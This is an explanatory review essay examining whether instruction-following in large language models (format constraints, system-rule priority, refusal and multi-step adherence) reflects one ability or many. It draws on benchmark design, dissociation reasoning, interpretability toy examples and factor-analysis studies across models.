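# Is instruction-following one capability or many in large language models?

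## What counts as instruction-following, and what would show it is one ability

In research on large language models, instruction-following means carrying out a written request, including any requirements for the form of the answer. A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Without further training, it continues documents. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks, and much of what that training adds is usually called instruction-following.

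Developers often report instruction-following as a single benchmark score, next to scores for mathematics and coding. But the term covers returning valid JSON, keeping an operator's rules when a customer pushes against them, declining a dangerous request, and holding to a plan through dozens of steps. These may rest on one ability, or on several that happen to improve together as models get better. If they rest on one, a company can use a simple formatting test to help predict how its assistant will handle requests it ought to decline. If they rest on several, the formatting test doesn't help with that prediction, and training that improves one kind of compliance can damage another without anyone noticing.

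### Four kinds of compliance in one conversation

Suppose an internet provider runs a support assistant. In the system prompt, the text that comes before the user's messages, the provider requires every reply to be a JSON object (a machine-readable format of named fields) and forbids the assistant to give legal advice. A customer asks why this month's bill has doubled. An answer in valid JSON meets an *output constraint*, a requirement on the form or content of an answer, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. Meeting such constraints is *format compliance*, and an answer can comply even if it is otherwise bad, such as a valid JSON object that gives the wrong amount for the bill.

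The customer finds the brackets annoying and asks for plain prose. JSON is no harder to write than before, but the provider and the customer now want different things. The provider's JSON instruction is a *system rule*, and it prevails under the *instruction hierarchy*, the order of priority among instructions (usually system over user over tool output). The customer then asks whether to sue, and the assistant should decline, which is a *refusal*. Assistants also refuse for safety, or because they lack the information or ability to help. The last case is a ten-step job, such as opening ten old invoices in turn and filing a correction for each. It requires *multi-step adherence*, which means following instructions over many steps, turns or tool calls, because the JSON rule still applies at the tenth invoice.

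The kinds overlap. The JSON requirement is both an output constraint and a system rule, and the long job includes all the earlier kinds. Compounding errors can also make one kind look weaker than another. An assistant that produces valid JSON 98% of the time, independently at each step, gets through all ten steps only 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). A poor score on long tasks is therefore not by itself evidence of a separate ability.

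Refusal differs from the other cases, in which the assistant does something a person in the conversation has asked for. A model that declines to help with a weapon disobeys the only person talking to it and obeys a policy that its developer trained into it. OpenAI (2025) states in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, that models should obey users and developers except where a request falls into specific categories that require refusal or a "safe completion". Under the October 2026 revision, OpenAI still sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

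Compliance can mean either doing what a message asks or refusing to, which complicates measurement. A model that does whatever the latest message asks will do well on word limits and badly on refusal. One that declines everything will pass every refusal test and fail the rest, so a usable refusal score also has to count *over-refusal*, declining a request that deserved an answer, as an error.

Even one kind of instruction can include different demands. Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, built 14 scenarios with 19 rules. Nine of the rules forbid something, such as revealing a secret key, and 10 require something. The open models of the time did much worse on the requirements than on the prohibitions.

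### How training produces the behaviour

Pretraining gives a model its language and knowledge, and post-training shapes how it behaves. In *instruction tuning*, also called supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on requests paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes how it generalises from these examples to other tasks. *Preference training* uses pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs, while older methods first fit a reward model to the preferences and then train the language model to score higher on it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, a fixed rule-based checker replaces the reward model, for example by counting words or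 trying to parse JSON.

Different kinds of compliance can come from the same training signal or from different ones. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes preference pairs that taught a model both to respect length limits and to recognise requests that warrant refusal. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports keeping instruction-following prompts out of the reward-model stage because the reward model could not reliably judge complex constraints. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives precise instruction-following its own reinforcement-learning domain, alongside mathematics, code and a general mix. Separate recipes mean that developers can and do train for one kind of compliance more than another, but they do not imply separate mechanisms in the finished network.

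The model also has to learn who is speaking. A *chat template* is a short program that turns a conversation into one stream of tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the usual roles as system, user and assistant, with special tokens marking where each message begins and ends. A system rule therefore has authority only through these markers and what the model learned about them in training. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records entirely different marker sequences for the same role in different model families, so a finding about system rules in one family may partly reflect its template.

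### Checking constraints by program

Most scores for output constraints come from IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They wanted a test that needs neither human raters nor a second model as judge, so they limited it to instructions that a short program can check. They defined 25 types, including JSON output, word counts, required and forbidden keywords, all lowercase, no commas, and an exact closing phrase. To make the prompts, they appended one to three randomly chosen instructions to a base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and edited the results by hand. This left 541 prompts.

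Exact checking can fail a response that followed the instruction. For example, a plain string match misses a required closing phrase if it appears in bold. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, it checks eight versions of each response: the original, and every combination of removing the emphasis marks, the first line and the last line. The response passes if any version does. This can also pass a response that broke an instruction, since removing the first line can bring an overlong answer under its limit.

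Each criterion gives two accuracies, the share of instructions that a model follows and the share of prompts in which it follows all of them. Under the strict criterion, GPT-4 in November 2023 followed 83.6% of instructions but followed all of them in only 76.9% of prompts. Google's smaller PaLM 2 S scored 55.8% and 43.1%. These figures are out of date. LLM Stats' *IFEval* lists 64 models with an average of about 80% and a best score of 95%, held by the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Because the top scores are so close to 100%, the benchmark separates strong models poorly.

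IFEval's scope is also narrow. It has no conflicting instructions from different speakers, no requests that a model should refuse, and no long tasks. One published prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words. The program only counts the words, so an answer with the wrong name would pass. Scale AI's *Instruction Following* objects that the need for automatic checking limits the scenarios and that the public test is prone to overfitting. Overfitting is a greater concern now that reinforcement-learning data include IFEval-style constraints, as in the open recipe in *OLMo-Detect*. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should also understand what people intend and use judgment where the instructions don't cover a case, which a word counter can't grade.

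Competence is another confound, since a model may fail an instruction because it cannot do the underlying task. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) addresses this with "instructional accuracy", which counts an instruction as followed if the answer is of the right type, even if it is wrong. For example, a model asked for a capital city can name the wrong city and still be counted as following the instruction. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) reviews work on the opposite failure, in which models solve a mathematical problem but miss the constraint on how to present it.

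### Three meanings of "one capability"

The claim that instruction-following is one capability can mean that one *factor* underlies the scores. A factor is an unobserved variable inferred from how scores on several tests rise and fall together, here across many models. The claim can also mean that there is one *mechanism*, so that within a given network all four kinds of compliance depend on the same components, and disabling those components breaks all four. Or it can mean that *training changes it as a whole*, so that fine-tuning on one kind of compliance shifts the others in the same direction. People easily confuse these meanings, but none implies another.

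A strong common factor can appear across models even when no shared ability produces it. Suppose every developer trains JSON output, system rules, refusal and long tasks on four separate datasets, and each dataset affects its own part of the network. If richer developers buy more of all four, the four scores will rise together across models and produce a strong factor, even though no component serves two kinds of compliance and more refusal data would not improve JSON output. Similarly, height and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

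The four kinds of instruction-following can depend on a shared mechanism even if their scores show no common factor across models. For example, every model might have an equally good component for locating the instruction in the prompt. Removing it would make all four kinds fail, but because it does not vary between models, it cannot make their scores vary together. The differences in scores would come from later components, which may vary independently and respond separately to training.

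Joint movement under training, where different instruction-following behaviours change together, is the least intuitive of the three. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that training a model on responses without the requests makes it follow instructions. Training on narrow material such as poetry has a similar effect, so a model tuned on poems still writes a recipe when asked for one. The paper's explanation is that pretrained models already encode the mapping from instructions to responses. If so, a small amount of training could bring out many separately stored behaviours together, even if they share no component. And if every model in a comparison had received that same training, it would not explain the remaining score differences.

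Training can improve some abilities without improving others equally. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that choosing smaller, better training sets raised scores on knowledge and answer quality but brought no matching gain on IFEval, where the full dataset kept its advantage. This separates constraint-keeping from answer quality, but leaves open whether the four kinds of compliance are separate from one another.

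### What a dissociation can show

A *dissociation* is a case in which one kind of compliance changes and another does not. Suppose that after a round of fine-tuning, a model fails at ten-step jobs but still handles single JSON replies. This would not show that the two have separate machinery, because long jobs are harder and a general weakening would affect them first. Neuropsychologists met the same problem with brain-injured patients. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, from which nobody would infer a separate system for rare words.

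Hans-Lukas Teuber's remedy, proposed in 1955, is to look for the reverse case as well. A dissociation is *double* when each of two abilities has changed without the other. The patient known as HM could repeat back six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material normally. KF did not fit the leading theory of the time, which held that information could enter long-term memory only through short-term memory. In a language model, the equivalent of the two patients is two altered copies of one network, one with damage that affects JSON but not refusal and the other with the reverse.

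The copies have to be compared with each other on each task. Suppose one underlying system supports both JSON and long jobs. Mild damage leaves one copy at 95% on JSON and 70% on long jobs, and severe damage leaves another at 5% and 20%. The second copy is worse at both tasks, but the pair looks like a double dissociation because the first copy does better on JSON than on long jobs and the second does the reverse. Tim Shallice's stricter test, as Davies presents it, rules this case out by requiring each copy to beat the other on one of the tasks.

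*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) shows why it is informative when two scores move in opposite directions. Suppose both scores depend only on the strength of a single process, and neither ever falls as that strength grows. If one score rises between two conditions, the process must have grown stronger, so the other score cannot have fallen. A rise in one score and a fall in the other therefore rules out any single process of this kind.

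Mu and colleagues reported a result close to this. The official chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which Meta and Google had tuned partly on safety data, followed the test's rules significantly less well than the untuned base models. If the same tuning made them better at declining harmful requests, as intended, the two scores moved in opposite directions. But this is unreliable evidence that the scores measure different abilities, because a single tendency towards caution could both raise the number of refusals and lower the number of valid JSON replies, since models often refuse with an apology in prose. Opposite movement is proof only if both scores rise with ability, which is another reason to score refusal both on requests the model should decline and on requests it should answer.

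Even a clean double dissociation does not prove that a system has separate modules. In 1995, David Plaut trained a network to map written words to meanings. As *Commentary on Thomas* recounts, damage to one set of connections hurt abstract words more, and damage to another hurt concrete words more, although the network had no module for either. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), Juola and Plunkett found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributed them to the extremes of a normal distribution of performance. A researcher who tries hundreds of ablations and reports the two most striking can mistake the same kind of variation for evidence of separate modules. Davies treats a double dissociation as evidence to weigh, with separate modules as one of several possible explanations.

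Two instruction-following behaviours can show a perfect double dissociation even though they share an early stage, reading the instruction. Suppose a model reads the instruction correctly 90% of the time and, when it does, succeeds 90% of the time at writing JSON and 90% of the time at declining to give legal advice. Each behaviour then succeeds 81% of the time overall. Halving the success rate of the JSON stage lowers valid JSON to about 40% and leaves declining at 81%, while halving that of the declining stage does the reverse. Only damage to the reading stage, which lowers both to about 40%, would reveal what they share.

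Failures divide roughly along this line. In *Beyond Instruction Following*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o a set of if-then rules, only one of which applied, and counted failures to pick the right rule separately from failures to carry it out. *Weight Patching* (2026) found that, inside a network, six IFEval tasks share a sequence of stages, but the components that carry out those stages are partly task-specific.

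### The interpretability tools, with two numbers

The search for shared and separate parts uses *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. At each token position the network has a vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer takes as input and adds to. In real models this vector contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the methods.

Suppose the residual stream holds (1, 1) after an ordinary request, and some layer adds (3, 4) when the prompt also requires JSON, giving (4, 5). The difference between the two cases, scaled to length one, is (0.6, 0.8). This vector is a *direction* in activation space, along which some property or behaviour varies. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. Here it could add 0.6 times the first number to 0.8 times the second. The result is 1.4 without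 the JSON requirement and 6.4 with it, so the threshold could be set halfway, at 3.9.

A probe may detect information that the network never uses, so researchers also need to intervene on the network. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations to test whether behaviour changes. For example, researchers could add (3, 4) to the (1, 1) of an ordinary request and check whether the reply comes out in JSON. *Ablation* removes a direction or component to test whether a behaviour depends on it. Removing the JSON direction from (4, 5) means subtracting 6.4 times (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.16, −0.12). The same operation on (1, 1) leaves the same vector, so later layers receive the same input whether or not the prompt required JSON.

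Now suppose a request for legal advice adds (4, −3). This vector lies along the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the JSON direction. The probe for legal-advice requests has a threshold of 2.7.

| Case | Activations | JSON probe | Legal-advice probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| JSON required | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Legal advice requested | (5, −2) | 1.4 | 5.2 |
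| Both | (8, 2) | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Both, JSON direction ablated | (4.16, −3.12) | 0 | 5.2 |
| Both, first number set to zero | (0, 2) | 1.6 | −1.2 |

Ablating the JSON direction removes the JSON signal and leaves the legal-advice signal unchanged. Zeroing the first number, which is equivalent to deleting a neuron, pushes both signals below their thresholds, so a researcher who tried only that would conclude that the two behaviours were one ability. Directions can also partly overlap. If the legal-advice signal had lain along (1, 0), about 53 degrees from the JSON direction, ablating the JSON direction would have reduced the legal-advice signal's strength by 36%.

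This also happens in trained networks. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tried to separate two that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with a smooth, saturating activation function, deleting the neurons most specialised for each task gave a double-dissociation index of 0.00. Rotating the activations and then deleting groups of directions raised the index to 0.37, and using a more flexible linear transformation instead raised it to 0.47. Their evidence from language models, on grammar and meaning, is weaker for this purpose because it is based on which sentences lie close together in each group of directions, rather than on what the model does after an ablation.

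The natural way to compare two kinds of compliance with probes is to train a probe on one and test it on the other, but how far the two appear to share a direction may depend on the wording of the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) ran this sort of test on true and false statements. With no instruction in the prompt, a probe trained on one arithmetic task transferred very well to factual questions (0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a probe trained on another arithmetic task transferred weakly. Adding an instruction to judge whether the statement was true noticeably improved the transfer from arithmetic to facts.

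## What scores across many models show

If a single factor underlies instruction-following, models that follow one kind of instruction well should tend to follow other kinds well too, by more than their general strength would predict. General strength has to be accounted for because strong models beat weak ones at almost everything. A model that writes better JSON than its rivals probably also solves harder equations, but that doesn't show that writing JSON and doing algebra are the same ability.

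### The factor model and partial correlation

Factor analysis starts from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. In its simplest form it assumes that

score = loading × ability + noise.

Ability is the unobserved factor, and the loading measures how strongly a test score depends on it. Noise covers whatever affects only that test, including badly worded questions and narrow skills that no other test requires. Analysts usually rescale scores and ability to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading is then the correlation between the test score and ability, and its square is the share of the score's variance that ability explains.

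Suppose a JSON test has a loading of 0.9 and a refusal test has a loading of 0.8. Ability then explains 81% of the variance in the JSON scores and 64% in the refusal scores. The noise in one test is uncorrelated with the noise in the other, so the scores correlate only through ability, and their correlation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Among models of equal ability, the two scores differ only by noise, and their correlation falls to zero. The *partial correlation* measures this. It is the correlation between two scores after subtracting from each the part that a third variable predicts. With ability as the third variable, it is (0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8) / √(0.19 × 0.36) = 0, where 0.19 and 0.36 are the shares of variance that ability does not explain.

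If the observed correlation were 0.80 with the same loadings, the partial correlation would be 0.31, and the two tests would share something beyond general ability. A distinct instruction-following factor would have to appear in the partial correlation, so a high raw correlation between two compliance tests is weak evidence for one. A correlation that remains after controlling for mathematics, coding and knowledge would be better evidence.

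Nobody observes ability directly, so factor analysis estimates the loadings whose products best reproduce the table of correlations. To decide how many factors to keep, analysts often use *parallel analysis*, in which they run the same calculation on a same-sized table of random numbers and keep only the factors that are stronger than chance produces. A related method, principal component analysis, finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much variance as possible. It does not separate out noise, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those from factor analysis.

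### One factor dominates most benchmark tables

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, took scores for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Most of the ten test science, mathematics, coding or general knowledge. IFBench, like IFEval, uses programs to check whether outputs meet given constraints. Two others test models as agents, Terminal-Bench at a command line and τ-Bench in conversations that involve tools. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

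IFBench had a loading of 0.861, so the general factor explains about 74% of the differences between models in meeting these constraints. Terminal-Bench (0.834) and τ-Bench (0.818) had similar loadings, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the highest at 0.943. Multiplying two tests' loadings gives the correlation expected from the general factor alone, which is 0.81 between IFBench and GPQA Diamond but only 0.70 between IFBench and τ-Bench. If IFBench and τ-Bench both also depended on a distinct instruction-following ability, their actual correlation would exceed 0.70. The lack of a second factor suggests that any such excess is small, or that it involves too few tests to produce one.

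Some of the other 26% of the IFBench variance could still reflect a separate skill. Only one of the ten benchmarks tests output constraints, so the analysis cannot distinguish an ability specific to them from measurement error. Separating the two would require several constraint benchmarks in the same table.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a similar pattern in a different collection of scores. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and combines 39 benchmarks into one capability index. For this analysis, Epoch kept the benchmarks created since 2023 and the models with at least eight scores, and filled each missing score with an estimate from the five most similar models. The first principal component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the main ones were fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it is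 close to an average of the scores. Filling gaps this way may make the scores look somewhat more uniform than they are.

The second component was only borderline stronger than chance. It gave positive weight to agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The name "Claudiness" comes from the five models that scored highest on it, all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Their high scores could reflect multi-step adherence, since agent tasks take many steps, but these tasks also require skill with software, and the component doesn't separate the two.

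How dominant the first factor looks also depends on which tests are included. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten recent models some tests adapted from neuropsychology. Scores on one of these, a set of visual pattern puzzles, had a correlation of just 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. Even tests that seem to need the same ability can correlate only weakly. A card-sorting task with changing rules correlated at 0.24 with a test of switching between tasks, although the researchers had paired them because both involve mental flexibility. With ten models, though, that correlation's true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.76.

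So we can't infer from IFBench's high loading how a refusal test would load. Developers compete to raise science, coding and agent scores, but they don't try to raise refusal rates in the same way, because a model that refuses more often isn't necessarily better.

### Why some studies find one factor and others find eight

The same correlations can support different descriptions. Suppose a study uses four tests, two of output constraints and two of refusal. One analyst reports a general factor plus a contrast between the two kinds of test, while another turns the axes by 45 degrees (a *rotation*) and reports two skills.

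| Test | General factor | Contrast | Constraint skill | Refusal skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Word limits | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Declining dangerous requests | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Declining legal advice | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

With more than one factor, you get the correlation between two tests by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. The first analyst's loadings give 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 for JSON and word limits, and 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24 for JSON and dangerous requests. The second analyst's loadings give the same correlations, apart from rounding. No amount of data on these four tests could show which description is right, although one sounds like evidence for a single ability and the other like evidence for two.

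*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) seems to come closest to isolating instruction-following. The researchers ran 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks, with three versions of the prompt for each task. The open models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The researchers extracted eight factors and chose a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated while concentrating each one on a few tasks. This rotation tends to spread a general factor across several specific ones, so finding eight skills here does not contradict finding a general factor elsewhere.

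The researchers called one of the eight factors "Truthfulness & Instruction-Following". Language models proposed a name for each factor based on its strongest tasks, and the researchers then refined it. For this factor, they single out TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and SQuALity, which tests summaries of long documents. Neither measures compliance with output constraints, and SQuALity loads much more strongly (0.78) on a different factor, for precision. "Gives accurate free-form answers" would describe these tasks at least as well.

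The factor also depends heavily on one model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, while other large models scored close to the mean. With 60 models, the squared scores on a standardised factor add up to about 60, and 5.2 squared is 27, so Gemini alone would account for roughly 45% of the spread. Gemini was also the main reason this factor correlated with model size (0.72) when the other seven factors hardly did. That correlation deserves little weight because the sizes of proprietary models are mostly undisclosed.

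In the factor's favour, Maimon and colleagues repeated the analysis five times, leaving out a random 30% of the models each time, and found nearly the same eight factors. There is an 83% chance that at least one of those runs left out Gemini, so the factor is probably not just a peculiarity of Gemini, even if its name is an overstatement.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, dealt with rotation differently. They analysed 285 open models on 12 benchmarks, including IFEval, and found that the fit improved sharply up to three underlying skills and levelled off after four. To fix the meaning of the four skills, they chose an anchor benchmark for each, with IFEval as the anchor for instruction-following, and required each anchor to depend on its skill alone. The data therefore support more than one dimension, but the researchers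 built the separate instruction-following skill into the model.

They could estimate how this skill relates to the others. Across model families, it correlated above 0.5 with the skill anchored to HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which models choose how an everyday scene continues. IFEval and HellaSwag come from different versions of the same leaderboard, and only 98 of the 285 models appear in both, so the estimate has less direct support than the total suggests. TruthfulQA scores also depended strongly on the IFEval skill. Both studies found an association between truthfulness and instruction-following, but the chat training that teaches models to follow instructions could also change how they answer TruthfulQA, which would link the scores without a shared ability.

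### Model size as a confounder

A *confounder* is a variable that makes two others rise and fall together by affecting both. Model size is an obvious candidate, because larger models do better on most tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factors in this literature are often proxies for size. In the earlier studies that Kearns reviews, the largest factor among 29 models had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, and size explained 25% of the variance in a general factor among 591 models.

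Kearns tested the idea on 4,395 open models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Their scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The leaderboard with these scores also had IFEval scores, but Kearns did not use them. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. In a standard factor model, the top factor explained 72% of the shared variance and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. Model size predicted 47% of the variance in this factor.

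Kearns then fitted a curve for each task to predict scores from model size, subtracted the predictions and correlated what remained. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about what the partial correlation formula gives. If size predicts 30% of the variance in scores on each of two tasks, a correlation of 0.64 becomes (0.64 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.49. In the data, size predicted between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task.

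Model size explains some of the correlation between task scores, but most of it remains after accounting for size. Models of the same size still differ in ways that affect many tasks at once, perhaps because some were trained longer or on better data.

Kearns's preferred model lets size influence the factors directly, and it splits the dominant factor into two large ones (41% and 36% of the shared variance) and a smaller one (14%). The split supports the argument less strongly than it appears to, because the model also rescales the scores. Accuracy cannot go above 100% or far below guessing, so the rescaling stretches differences near those limits. On a two-choice test, going from 95% to 99% then counts for about five times as much as going from 75% to 79%. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the factors were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling, rather than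 size, therefore seems to have split the dominant factor. A finding of one general factor can thus depend on the scale used for accuracy.

If larger models do better because they have more of some general ability, removing the effect of size also removes part of that ability. Similarly, holding years of schooling fixed when comparing pupils' reading and spelling would remove part of what the two skills share, since pupils learned both at school. The correlation of 0.48 with size removed is therefore not obviously a better measure of what the tasks share than 0.64.

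Model size may matter less for output constraints. Cai and colleagues estimated the effect of size on the instruction-following skill at 0.190, compared with 0.840 for common sense and 0.656 for logical reasoning, although its effect on instruction-following was larger for models trained on more text. They attribute the weak link to post-training, where models often acquire instruction-following. If they are right, how much each developer invested in post-training confounds compliance scores more than size does. That is harder to correct for, because developers publish parameter counts more readily than details of their fine-tuning data.

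### Which kinds of compliance the studies cover

| Study | Models | Tests | Main result | Compliance tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% of variance | Output constraints; agent tasks |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Up to 39 | First component, about half of variance | Agent tasks |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors | Indirect at most |
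| Cai and colleagues | 285 | 12 | Four skills | Output constraints |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Top factor, 72% of shared variance | None |

None of these five studies compares all four kinds of compliance in the same models. Output constraints are the best represented, through IFEval and IFBench. Agent tasks depend on multi-step adherence, but a model can also fail them because it cannot write the code or find the right button. None of the results isolates obedience to a system rule when a user tries to override it, and the tests that define the factors include no refusal benchmark.

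The factor closest to refusal is the one Maimon and colleagues named "Social & Ethical Judgment". The task with the highest loading on it, at only 0.38, is CivilComments, in which models label online comments as toxic or not. A model could be good at labelling toxic comments but bad at declining to write them.

These studies provide no evidence on whether refusal shares a factor with the other kinds of compliance. They do show that performance on output constraints and on agent tasks closely follows general capability. This is a reason to doubt that benchmark scores reveal a distinct instruction-following ability, since most of what IFBench shares with the agent tests is also shared with tests of science and mathematics.

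The age and type of the models also limit the findings. Kearns's data end in March 2025 and include only open models. Maimon and colleagues fitted their factors to 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of 12 newer ones. The error was 0.32 to 0.42 for the newer models, against 0.10 for the earlier ones, so a factor structure from one generation of models may describe the next poorly.

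### The "deep" and "contingent" readings

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for a dominant factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks. A developer can raise only that ability, and raising it improves performance on all the tasks. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because developers work on all of them, like the richer developers who buy more of all four kinds of training data.

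For compliance, the deep reading is that a JSON score equals 0.9 × ability + noise and a refusal score equals 0.8 × ability + noise. The contingent reading keeps the same coefficients but replaces ability with the developer's budget. Under both readings, the two scores have a correlation of 0.72, which falls to zero once the common variable is held fixed. Data from more models would give a more precise estimate of the correlation but would not show whether the common variable is ability or budget.

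The two readings predict different results if a developer doubles its refusal data and changes nothing else. On the contingent reading, the refusal score should improve and the JSON score should stay the same. On the deep reading, the extra data help with refusal only by raising the common ability, so the JSON score should improve too. Both readings are extreme cases, and real models could combine a substantial shared ability with skills that need their own training.

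Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic departed from the usual practice of improving everything at once and concentrated on coding agents. Its models became very good at agent tasks without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, the Claudiness component is barely distinguishable from chance. Epoch AI suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, since they would need less of this data if skills transferred freely. But companies might buy it even if it also improved other skills.

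It also suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether the score still follows general capability. Outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data. To test compliance, researchers could at least invent a new kind of constraint, though the data might still contain a similar one.

Comparing models that differ in only one stage of training avoids some of these problems. Cai and colleagues compared the Yi-1.5 models, from the Chinese company 01.AI, with the chat versions fine-tuned from them. The chat versions were clearly better on the skill anchored to IFEval, but differed little in mathematics, common sense or logical reasoning. Size and pretraining can't explain this, because each chat model has the same size and pretraining as its base model. If instruction-following were just general capability,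 fine-tuning could not have raised it so much while barely changing the other skills.

This is a single dissociation in one model family, and the fine-tuning may have brought out an ability the base models already had. It also separates output constraints from reasoning, rather than from another kind of compliance. Researchers would need to score the same pairs of base and chat models on refusal and obedience to system rules to learn whether these changed along with the IFEval skill.

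## Output constraints: how compliance differs from one type to another

An IFEval score averages over many types of constraint, so two models with the same score can fail on different types. If format compliance itself consists of separate abilities, no single ability can explain format compliance, refusal and multi-step adherence together.

### Compliance by type, position and combination

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called MOSAIC. Each of its 4,000 prompts asks for a short business text, such as a marketing email for wireless earbuds, and adds between 1 and 20 constraints from a pool of 21. Every constraint appears about equally often at every list length, so none can score badly just because it appeared mostly in prompts with many others. The constraints are in the system prompt, but the user never challenges them,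 so the test doesn't involve the instruction hierarchy. Programs check form and wording, and GPT-4o-mini judges the rest, such as whether the text supports its claims.

The table gives the percentage of responses that followed five of the constraints.

| Model | Valid JSON | Lists with dashes | Two or three paragraphs | Target reading ease | No contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 97 | 76 | 77 | 100 |
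| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 81 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 34 | 99 | 68 | 100 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 99 | 75 | 57 | 78 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 97 | 7 | 95 | 42 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 42 | 99 | 54 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 66 | 85 | 60 | 99 |

All seven models nearly always returned valid JSON, but on dashed lists they ranged from 7% to 99%. General strength doesn't explain the order, since the small Llama model did much better than Claude. Which constraint is harder also depends on the model. Mixtral beat Qwen3 by 41 points on dashed lists but lost to it by 42 on keeping the text to two or three paragraphs. A response passed the list test if at least half its lines began with a dash, so a model that marks its lists with asterisks or numbers would fail.

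A constraint's position in the list also mattered. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably, while Gemini, Claude and Mixtral did better on later ones, although scores for Gemini and Claude dropped abruptly at position 20. Scores for position 20 come only from prompts with 20 constraints, whereas scores for position 1 include much shorter lists, and nearly all the models did worse with more than 15 constraints. A decline towards the end could therefore reflect the length of the list rather than the constraint's position, but length can't explain why some models did better on later constraints.

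Some constraints hinder each other. In five of the seven models, meeting the target for reading ease correlated negatively (−0.28 to −0.34) with using a set of required keywords, probably because phrases such as "noise cancellation" contain long words, which lower the readability score of any text. Other pairs correlated positively, such as keeping paragraphs short and keeping the whole text short in Qwen3 (0.78).

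These correlations are less trustworthy than the compliance rates. In Qwen3, one of the largest conflicts is between JSON and a required opening marker, with a correlation of −0.53. But Purpura and colleagues also report that Qwen3 included the marker every time, and a score that never varies can't correlate with anything. The correlations must come from some measure other than these pass rates.

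### Why ordinary scores count habit as obedience

The models avoided contradictions at least 99% of the time when asked to. But a model rarely contradicts itself in a marketing email anyway, so the instruction may have made no difference. An ordinary compliance score still counts these cases as successes.

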